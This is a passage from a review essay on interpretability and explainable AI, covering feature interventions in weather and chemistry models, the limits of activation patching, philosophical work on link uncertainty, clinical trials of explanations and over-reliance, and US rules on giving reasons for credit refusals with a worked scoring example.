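Returning the convection feature to normal weakened the predicted storms, reducing the fall in pressure at their centres by a median of 2.5 hPa. Doing the same to the rotation feature reduced it by a median of 3.0 hPa. Features that were active about as often but had no physical association with the storm had a median effect of less than 0.1 hPa. This is good evidence that these two features affect GraphCast's storms, and that disturbing just any feature would not have the same effect.

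GraphCast usually predicts too little intensification, so Gu and Last also tried strengthening the features. With the best setting for each storm, the median error in central pressure fell by 51% for the convection feature and 42% for the rotation feature. But a forecaster can't know the best setting in advance. When the researchers chose the setting using the other six storms, the convection feature made the forecasts worse, with a median error of 7.4 hPa against 6.4 hPa for the unmodified model. The rotation feature reduced the error to 2.5 hPa. Simply adding the average error from the other storms did slightly better, at 2.3 hPa.

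Gu and Last's argument that their method locates the error in specific features goes further than the evidence. Strengthening a feature can compensate for a fault elsewhere in the network, just as turning up the heating warms a room that is cold because of an open window.

Their most surprising result concerns a feature with no recognisable weather pattern. When they shifted all the input weather east or west around the globe, the feature stayed at the same mesh points, so it evidently belongs to GraphCast's grid and not to the atmosphere. Yet removing it raised the error by 19% in two-day forecasts of the height at which air pressure is 500 hPa, while removing another feature with similar coverage made almost no difference. An auditor who examined only the features with physical names would have missed an important part of the computation.

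Gu and Last have shown that this feature matters, but nobody yet knows what it does. They suggest that such features might carry local signals to other parts of the globe. In a first test, removing a grid feature had a negligible effect on the changes that strengthening the rotation feature produced, so the idea has no support so far.

### An accurate pollution model with negative ozone

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta et al., 2026) examines a version of Microsoft's Aurora that forecasts air pollution. In its developers' tests, Aurora matched or beat a leading conventional forecasting system on 76% of targets. The paper also uses sparse autoencoders. Removing the feature that contributed most to Aurora's internal state changed surface ozone by an average of 0.84 parts per billion, and by as much as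 24 in single grid cells.

These features clearly affect the forecast, but the researchers couldn't match them to chemical processes. Removing one changed the forecasts for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and the other pollutants at once, in patterns that mostly resembled large-scale weather and geography.

Changing the inputs showed more clearly what Aurora had learned about chemistry. When the researchers added 5 parts per billion each of two nitrogen oxides everywhere, ozone fell in 89% of surface cells after 12 hours. This is partly right, since nitric oxide destroys ozone in many places, but some predicted concentrations were negative, which is impossible. Aurora also smoothed away the smoke plumes from three large wildfires, while the conventional system kept them. Interventions on Aurora's internals showed that certain features matter, but these simpler tests of its inputs and outputs showed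 that its chemistry is incomplete.

### Patients and company reports

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) uses *activation patching* to change the gender or race of the typical patients that language models describe. Activation patching means running a model on two inputs and copying some internal values from the first run into the second, which then continues. For each condition, the researchers generated 1,000 descriptions before and after patching. Patching one layer affected gender more strongly than race. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better for race, which suggests that information about race is more spread out.

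The experiment shows where to intervene in the model to change who appears in a description. It does not show whether the model's diagnoses depend on gender through the same layer, and it cannot show how common a disease is in each group, because that requires data on patients.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) describes a similar use in finance. An analyst runs a model on a company's report and on a corrupted copy, then tests which internal values account for the change in predicted bankruptcy. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains that patching measures the effect of whatever differs between the two inputs. If the copy changes both the company's debt and its revenue, the result can't show which mattered.

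### What an intervention can miss

Any large enough disturbance will change a network's output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) therefore examines how much effect any change of the same size in the same place would have. This matters for Aurora because Hu and colleagues removed the features that contributed most to the internal state, so some effect was to be expected. The MambaVision paper also reviews other warnings. In one language model study, the layer where patching seemed to locate a fact was not a good guide to the best layer for editing it. Another found that patching can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

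Changing one part at a time can also miss parts that can substitute for each other. Suppose a network predicts a flood if either of two memory cells is high, and both are. Setting either cell alone to zero doesn't change the prediction, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters, even though setting both to zero removes the flood prediction.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the usual patching measure mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components, so a component can look more or less important than it is. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested pairs of places in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when the researchers patched both places together. Testing every combination is infeasible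 in a network with thousands of features, but researchers can at least test the few they name as important, both together and separately.

### From the model to the world

Even a complete explanation of GraphCast's storms would only partly explain real ones. Gu and Last measured errors against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. For their seven storms, the lowest pressures in ERA5 were more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. A forecast storm can therefore match ERA5 perfectly and still be far weaker than the real one.

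The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this second step is the main limit on how much people can learn from opaque models. She calls the problem *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent.

Her first example is a model that anyone can understand. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent two groups of people. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though the rule lets coins stay where they are in a local minority. This shows how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences. It doesn't show why any real city is segregated. That requires evidence about why people move, which closer study of the model could not provide. Such evidence came years later and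 was limited.

Some details of a computation also don't affect what we can learn from it. If a climate model uses factorials (such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), a program can calculate them in at least two ways, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is a sign of cancer, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white patients in the training data.
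- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It did poorly on diabetes without complications, possibly because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having the test reveals little. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The link is weaker.
- The last guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its developers presented it as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But they acknowledged that it used grooming and photographic conventions, which have nothing to do with those hormones. The link to the theory is very weak.

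People can learn different amounts from these three networks although all are equally opaque, so Sullivan concludes that opacity isn't what makes the difference.

### Whether the link can be checked without looking inside

The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but because it holds opacity constant, it can't rule out that opacity matters too. Other philosophers have raised this objection, and they also reject the analogy with factorials. Anyone can check a factorial program against the short definition of a factorial, but no such definition exists for what a trained network computes. Even for black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on each side, there are about 10<sup>236</sup> possible inputs, and a standard data set gives the right answer for 70,000 of them.

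A more serious objection is that checking the link usually requires some knowledge of the model. Suppose doctors often placed a ruler beside the suspicious moles they photographed. The medical evidence about how moles look supports the skin cancer network only if the network uses the moles and not the rulers.

Sullivan accepts part of this. She says that researchers need a general idea of what a model relies on, and that saliency maps can provide it. That seems too optimistic, given how badly such maps have done in tests. She later restated her view to say that the higher-level features a model relies on matter, not the inner details. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that when mistakes would be more harmful, people should demand both stronger outside evidence and more transparency. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much one has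 to know about the network, and for what purpose. A network can suggest a hypothesis about a disease even if nobody knows how the network works, but explaining why a patient fell ill requires much more.

Another reply is that machine learning models may not be comparable to Schelling's board. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* treats them as highly simplified toy models of the world, but Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) treats them as phenomenological models, which summarise observations without describing what produces them. If Jensen's comparison is better, researchers could trace every step of a streamflow network and find nothing that corresponds to groundwater.

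Both sides are partly right about applied papers. Examining a network's internals can't supply evidence about a river, but without some knowledge of what the network relies on, it is hard to tell whether the evidence about the river supports the network. That knowledge can also come from changing the inputs, which was enough in Wi and Steinschneider's warming experiment.

### Two views from hydrology

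*How much X is in XAI* (Maier, Taghikhah and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests of that kind are older than machine learning. Hydrologists have long used *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how a model's output responds when its inputs or parameters change, and *break-even analysis*, which finds how far something must change before a different decision becomes better. The paper argues that many explainable AI methods are very similar to these and should join the existing toolkit. I think this is fair, because SHAP adds a rule for dividing up a prediction but still works by changing a model's inputs and recording how the output changes.

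Their stronger claim is that researchers should worry less about explaining models and more about building models worth explaining. They argue that the pursuit of accuracy has produced models with thousands or even millions of poorly defined parameters, and that these models generally don't capture hydrological processes robustly. In the University of Adelaide's *XAI benefits to hydrological modelling obscured by hype*, Maier describes a model from earlier work that was trained on a large data set and predicted a creek's flow very well, even though rain reduced the flow in the model.

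The pulse and warming experiments support the concern about accurate models, but they provide less evidence that size is the problem. Wi and Steinschneider got a more sensible response to warming by constraining a network's structure, so such constraints seem to matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

Maier and colleagues also write that there is "little value" in explaining relationships that don't reflect real processes. That is true if the aim is to learn about the creek. But someone had to examine the model to find that rain reduced the flow it predicted, and finding such faults is one of the best uses of these methods.

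Slater and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities of ML and explainable AI in large-sample hydrology*, are more hopeful, describing machine learning as a powerful tool for gaining insight into hydrological processes, especially when one model covers hundreds or thousands of catchments. A large sample helps because a pattern that appears in many different catchments is less likely to be a peculiarity of one river. But it doesn't remove the problem of cause and effect. The LSTM trained on 531 American basins still responded implausibly to warming.

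The unsolved problems that Slater and colleagues list include identifying causal relationships and dealing with interpretations that vary by model and method. Ford's flood rankings, for example, changed with the region and the other inputs. The two papers therefore disagree less about the evidence than about how much to expect from the methods while these problems remain.

In *CauSTream*, Wan, Shah and colleagues (2025) try to learn causal relationships directly. Their model forecasts the flow of three American river systems and produces two diagrams of causes, one linking weather variables and the other linking river gauges. They call the diagrams interpretable because the diagrams agree with established knowledge. Some of that agreement is built in, because a map of the river network prevents the model from linking gauges that aren't connected.

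The proof that the model can recover the true causes also depends on assumptions, including that random disturbances at different gauges are independent. This is doubtful, because the same storm can affect several gauges. The model also allows a delay of only one day between gauges, although water can take four to nine days to travel between two places on the Brazos River in Texas. Dam releases would provide a stronger test than agreement with what hydrologists already believe. Dam operators know when and how much water they released, so Wan and colleagues could use the diagram to predict which gauges should rise and when, then check the gauge records.

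## From "interpretable" to "trustworthy"

A model is *trustworthy* if it is reliable enough for a stated use, and *trusted* if people actually rely on it. A model can be reliable for one use and not for another, so the use has to be stated. Wi and Steinschneider's Great Lakes LSTM predicted past flow well, so a hydrologist could reasonably use it to fill a gap in an old river record, but its odd response to warming makes it a poor choice for planning a reservoir for the 2080s.

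People can trust a bad model or ignore a good one. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in a working emergency department where 45 physicians received accurate predictions with heat maps and didn't change their diagnoses.

Many papers instead measure how much people *say* they trust a model. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and people's answers can differ from what they do. In a pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants (mostly nurses) reported less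 trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, found that the format of an explanation changed 22 doctors' trust ratings but had no significant effect on their accuracy, which did depend on how often the AI was right.

### When the explanation agrees with the experts

Authors often get from "interpretable" to "trustworthy" with an argument like this:

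1. SHAP shows which inputs the model relies on most.
2. Experts already consider those inputs important.
3. So the model works in a sensible way, and people can trust it.

*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports that its SHAP ranking matched clinical experience and that five clinicians generally found the explanations understandable. It warns that this isn't evidence of clinical benefit. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* makes a stronger claim. Eleven of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on a heartbeat "increases trust", and the paper calls the survey results "a strong validation" of its approach. But the survey asked for opinions, so it can't show whether the reports would help a cardiologist notice a wrong prediction.

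How much agreement should count depends on how much more often it occurs with sound models than with unsound ones:

odds of soundness after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement | sound) / P(agreement | unsound)

Suppose half of all models for a task are sound, and explanations agree with experts for 95% of the sound models and 80% of the unsound ones. Agreement then raises the chance that a model is sound from 50% to only 54%. If explanations agreed with experts for only 20% of the unsound models, agreement would raise that chance to 83%.

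An unsound model can easily pass a check that its top-ranked inputs are known risk factors, because authors usually choose the inputs themselves, often from the medical literature. If they start with 20 known risk factors, the top five will always be known risk factors, even if the ranking is random.

Authors also tend to see the ranking before they look for support. Common diseases have been studied so much that authors can probably find a paper linking almost any routine measurement to the outcome. Disagreement may also go unpublished. If the authors would have changed the inputs, tried another explanation method or dropped the plot after an odd result, readers will see agreement whatever the model is like. The two probabilities in the formula are then equal, and readers learn nothing from the agreement.

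*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shows how researchers can make a model's explanations agree with medical knowledge by design. Its network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. According to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the network relied heavily on records of past injections, including ones that didn't match the regimen it was predicting, and for some regimens it hardly used blood sugar. The researchers took this conflict with medical knowledge as a sign that the explanation methods needed improving. They may be right, but a network could also predict doses fairly well by copying earlier ones, in which case the SHAP results reflected a real weakness in the network.

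The researchers then developed a new explanation method that minimises

(mismatch with the network's output) + Σ<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub> × (violation of medical rule *k*)

Larger λ values bring the explanation closer to the medical rules but may make it match the network less closely. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and the team kept revising the rules until the specialists confirmed that the explanations matched medical common sense. Because the team revised the rules to get the specialists' agreement, that agreement can't be evidence about the network.

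The same study also gave clinicians deliberately faulty explanations in 10 cases, without their knowledge. If faulty explanations help as much as real ones, the benefit can't come from their content. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, but more papers should use this test.

Agreement with researchers' expectations would be much better evidence if they wrote them down before running SHAP, added inputs that shouldn't matter, and committed to reporting the result either way. They could also run the same comparison on a model they know to be wrong. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues did this for soil moisture, and their deliberately implausible model passed almost as easily as the sensible one.

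### Readable models and missed mistakes

An explanation might make even an unreliable model safer to use by helping people notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some could see the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two inputs or eight. Nearly all the predictions were the same in every group, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

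People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed its predictions, even though following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

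The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. This explanation fits all four experiments and suggests two easy remedies: asking people for their own estimate first and flagging unusual cases.

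The participants were laypeople, and the finding about mistakes depends on a few strange apartments. Readable models can still help people find errors. The researchers knew which apartments to invent because they had read the weights and seen that the model overvalued bathrooms. They had time to study the model and were looking for a weakness, while the participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

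### A biased model and 457 clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps that explained the predictions.

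Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Adding the reported changes to that figure gives their accuracy with each kind of help:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and the heat maps didn't prevent that harm. They improved accuracy with the biased model by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be zero.

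In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and has nothing to do with pneumonia. These explanations were implausible but apparently faithful, a combination that ought to make a doctor suspicious. Better faithfulness alone probably wouldn't have helped, because the clinicians still had to work out what the highlighted bones meant.

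People sometimes read more into this trial than it shows. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports the 9.1-point fall in accuracy with explanations, in a passage about explanations making errors harder to detect, but leaves out the 11.3-point fall without them. The trial gives no sign that the heat maps made accuracy worse. It also can't rule out a benefit of 7.2 points, which would be nearly two thirds of the 11.3-point loss. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about nine times as many clinicians to reliably detect a benefit of 2.3 points.

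### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Newer trials are more favourable to explanations, at least on average accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave reasons in terms dermatologists use. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. However, everyone saw the images first with predictions alone and then again with explanations, so some of the gain may come from the second look.

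*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 101 American radiologists to different kinds of help from GPT-4, a language model. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. This is the largest benefit in these trials, but the explanation may not account for all of it, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it didn't.

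When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect, though this left fewer cases to compare. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the step-by-step explanations still had an advantage.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that explanations help physicians identify and correct errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists repeated the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the step-by-step explanation and 30.6% with the standard output. A third group, which saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, repeated GPT-4's wrong first choice 80% of the time.

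Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Reported trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. The second figure probably overstates the benefit of explanations, because it doesn't always separate their effect from that of the predictions. For example, the reviewers counted a study of 35 neurosurgeons as positive because their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI predictions and heat maps. Predictions alone had raised it to 87.7%, and the further 0.8 points with heat maps weren't statistically significant. The studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 of them at high risk of bias.

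### Why better accuracy isn't enough

An explanation can improve average accuracy just by making people defer to the AI more often. Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about 100 patients, and the AI is right about 70 of them and the doctor about the other 30. If the doctor defers half the time, regardless of who is right, the final diagnosis is correct for 35 + 15 = 50 patients. If a persuasive explanation makes the doctor defer 80% of the time, still regardless of who is right, it is correct for 56 + 6 = 62.

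Accuracy has gone up by 12 points, but the doctor is no better at telling good advice from bad. The doctor now accepts 24 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 15. If the hospital later changes its routine and the AI becomes right in only 30 of the 100 disagreements, a doctor who still accepts its advice at the same rate will make 38 correct diagnoses.

Researchers therefore need to report how often people adopt the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and how often they keep their own answer when only they are right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both in a study of 46 physicians. The physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23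 right ones.

Both rates varied greatly with whether physicians thought a citation supported the system's answer. Physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted the system's right one 77% of the time when they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time when they thought none did. When the physician had been right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 cases with it. These counts are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those already inclined to accept an answer may have rated its citations more generously. Still, it is worrying that physicians usually gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

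*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) tested persuasion more directly. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that used photographs and written specifications. Some participants could see whether the two sources led to the same conclusion. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its sources agreed, but seeing them agree still made people follow the advice more. Written explanations helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. The participants made much the same mistake as a reader who is impressed when SHAP agrees with the textbooks, since in both cases the agreement may be very weak evidence that the model is right.

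Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that AI predictions improved people's performance and that explanations added nothing more. The newer trials give reason to doubt that this holds for every kind of explanation. But very few studies test safety directly. Only six in Ud Din's review did, for example by including deliberately wrong AI predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of the deliberately wrong predictions. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think, such as arguments for opposing diagnoses.

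Expertise seems to matter too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which explanations made laypeople defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but not always. So explanations can help people judge a model, but any particular explanation may not.

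### Explanation or validation

This evidence bears on a dispute in medicine about what should make doctors trust a model. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are "a false hope" for decisions about individual patients (quoted in Atf and Lewis). They preferred thorough validation, which tests how well a model predicts for new patients, including those at other hospitals.

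The philosopher Alex John London had made a related argument in 2019, that doctors were right to use aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. In 2021 Durán and Jongsma also based trust on demonstrated reliability, which can come from testing and a good track record. Some clinicians seem to view trust similarly. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, five cardiovascular professionals said that trust in such systems builds slowly through continued use, and that explanations can help build it but can't replace that use.

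One reply is that validation can't cover conditions that haven't happened yet. Aspirin is the same drug in every hospital, but a model that passed every test can fail when local practices change, such as the timing of blood tests. Supporters of validation can answer that hospitals should monitor a model after they start using it. That's sensible, but monitoring relies on patient outcomes, and some patients may be harmed before there are enough outcomes to reveal a problem.

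The best evidence for this reply is the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, which ordinary validation would have missed. But researchers and doctors found it during the project, before anyone used a model in patient care. Ghassemi's objection is mainly about patient care, and heat maps gave the clinicians in Jabbour's study little help. Both sides can be right if developers need to understand a model and the doctors who use it mostly need to know how reliable it is.

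Another reply is that doctors need reasons to contest a prediction. If a model gives only a 70% risk of sepsis, a doctor who disagrees can't tell what it got wrong. An explanation might show that the model relied on a blood test result that the laboratory has since corrected. This is a good argument for showing doctors the data that went into a prediction. It is a weaker argument for SHAP or heat maps, because most experiments that measured whether explanations help people reject wrong predictions found little or no improvement. Doctors can also contest a prediction using facts the model doesn't have, such as how the patient looks today.

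Chen and colleagues call the division between validating a model and explaining it artificial, because a developer can do both, and both help justify the model's recommendations. They are right in principle, but many papers explain a model without validating it much. Most of the 75 sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed included explanations, but only 38 reported calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients given a 20% risk of death die. The reviewers judged 45 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the studies analysed their data.

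Doctors also can't take validation into account if they aren't told about it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* didn't tell physicians whether its AI system had been validated, and suggests they probably assumed it had.

### What would settle it

A fairly simple trial could test whether explanations help clinicians. Every clinician would see the same predictions, including some wrong ones. One group would get no explanations, another the real explanations, and a third explanations shuffled between patients. The case for explanations would be much stronger if the real ones led clinicians to reject more of the wrong predictions but no more of the right ones, and the shuffled ones did not. The errors should come from realistic changes, such as a hospital moving its blood tests to midnight, because validation is said to miss errors of that kind.

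If real and shuffled explanations did equally well, that would favour Ghassemi's side. The same would be true if a fourth group saw only the model's error rate for similar patients and caught just as many mistakes.

A trial like this wouldn't show whether developers should be able to understand their models. To learn that, hospitals would need to record how they discover faults in the models they use. Thorough validation and monitoring may be enough if monitoring usually catches faults before anyone is harmed. But if people usually find the faults first by examining the models, as they did with asthma, hospitals have a good reason to insist on models that someone can examine.

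## Reasons given to a person refused credit

A person refused a loan wants to know why the lender turned her down, whether it had its facts right and what she could change. The lender has already acted on its model, so she isn't deciding whether to trust it. American and European law both entitle her to some of the information she wants. She needs an explanation of her own case, and a ranking of inputs by their importance to the model overall doesn't provide one, even if researchers have tested that ranking thoroughly.

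### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. When a lender takes an *adverse action*, such as refusing a loan, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit, it must give the applicant a written statement of specific reasons or tell her how to get one.

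The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, says in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that a lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or scored too low. If it used a scoring system, it may give only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. It can use the checklist on a sample form, but ticking the item closest to the real reason isn't good enough.

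The regulation's official commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. A lender that scored the age of an applicant's car has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The reasons have to be faithful to the model, but they don't have to be plausible.

A lender also "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can give "credit utilisation" as a reason without saying what level would have been low enough.

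The CFPB document gives two purposes for requiring lenders to explain a refusal. The requirement discourages discrimination, and it helps applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit. Both purposes depend on reasons that people can recognise. A lender could hardly give "component 17" as a specific reason, so the law comes close to requiring readable inputs, though the model's form can be unreadable if the lender can still work out accurate reasons.

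### Which federal guidance is still in force

The CFPB document was a circular, a policy statement about how the bureau reads the law. It dealt with lenders whose models are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The bureau said that these lenders must still give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. In an endnote, it warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". In a second circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders who use AI can't rely on the sample checklist when its reasons are inaccurate or too general.

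Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The notice says the bureau now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, that it is cutting back its own enforcement, and that nobody has a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It also says much of the old guidance went beyond the law, but doesn't specifically criticise these two circulars.

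The duty still applies. NCLC (2025), a guide for consumer lawyers, notes that the withdrawal did not change the statutes, Regulation B or its official commentary. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the statement of reasons.

The trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026. Liput's description is so close to the 2022 circular that he may have confused the two. Lenders shouldn't cite the new circular without seeing its text, but their duty under Regulation B is the same whether or not it exists.

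Federal enforcement will probably be weaker, since the bureau says it will enforce only where a statute requires it to. Some states are adding their own requirements. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct errors. An applicant could then spot an income entered with a missing zero. But she couldn't tell from the data alone which facts counted against her, and a loan model can use more than a hundred.

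### One applicant, several accurate lists of reasons

Even a lender with a completely readable model has to make a choice before it can name the principal reasons. Suppose it uses this score (all the numbers here are invented):

Score = 600 − *u* + 3*h* − 20*q*

Here *u* is credit utilisation in percent, *h* is years of credit history, and *q* is the number of recent inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit. An applicant with 60% utilisation, four years of history and two inquiries scores 600 − 60 + 12 − 40 = 512. The pass mark is 550, so the lender refuses her.

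To say where she lost points, the lender has to compare her file with another. An ideal file might have no utilisation, 30 years of history and no inquiries. Compared with that file, she loses 60 points for utilisation, 3 × (30 − 4) = 78 for history and 40 for inquiries, so her main problem is a short history. But a typical approved applicant might have 30% utilisation, ten years of history and one inquiry. Compared with that applicant, she loses 30 points for utilisation, 18 for history and 20 for inquiries, so her main problem is utilisation. Both lists are arithmetically correct for the same model and the same applicant.

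Regulation B's official commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons it gives. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or those on which she fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

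The table adds those two groups to the example. The average file in each happens to score 556.

| Compared with | Utilisation, history, inquiries | Points lost on utilisation | Points lost on history | Points lost on inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal file | 0%, 30 years, 0 | 60 | **78** | 40 |
| Typical approved file | 30%, 10 years, 1 | **30** | 18 | 20 |
| People who only just passed | 45%, 7 years, 1 | 15 | 9 | **20** |
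| All applicants | 38%, 8 years, 1.5 | **22** | 12 | 10 |

Of the two methods in the commentary, one gives inquiries as the main reason and the other gives utilisation. A lender could defend either, but would have more trouble defending the ideal file, which ranks history first although both accepted methods rank it lower.

If the model has only three inputs, the lender could list all of them on the notice, and their order would matter little. With 100 inputs, only a few will appear, and the choice of comparison group can determine which ones.

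It also affects how useful the notice is. She needs 38 more points, which she could get by cutting her utilisation to 22%. She would gain 40 once both inquiries were too old to count. Getting the points from a longer credit history alone would take almost 13 years. A notice based on the ideal file would therefore give most prominence to her short credit history, the factor she can do least about.

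Lenders that use SHAP also choose a comparison group through their reference data, even if they accept the software's default sample. For a score that adds up points, SHAP with independent filling gives the gaps in the table with the opposite sign, if the reference data are the files of the comparison group. Boosted trees don't have separate points for each input, so a bank can't apply the commentary's methods directly and depends on software to divide up the score. Retraining the model can also change the main reason, as it did in Caraker and colleagues' simulation.

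### The European right to an explanation

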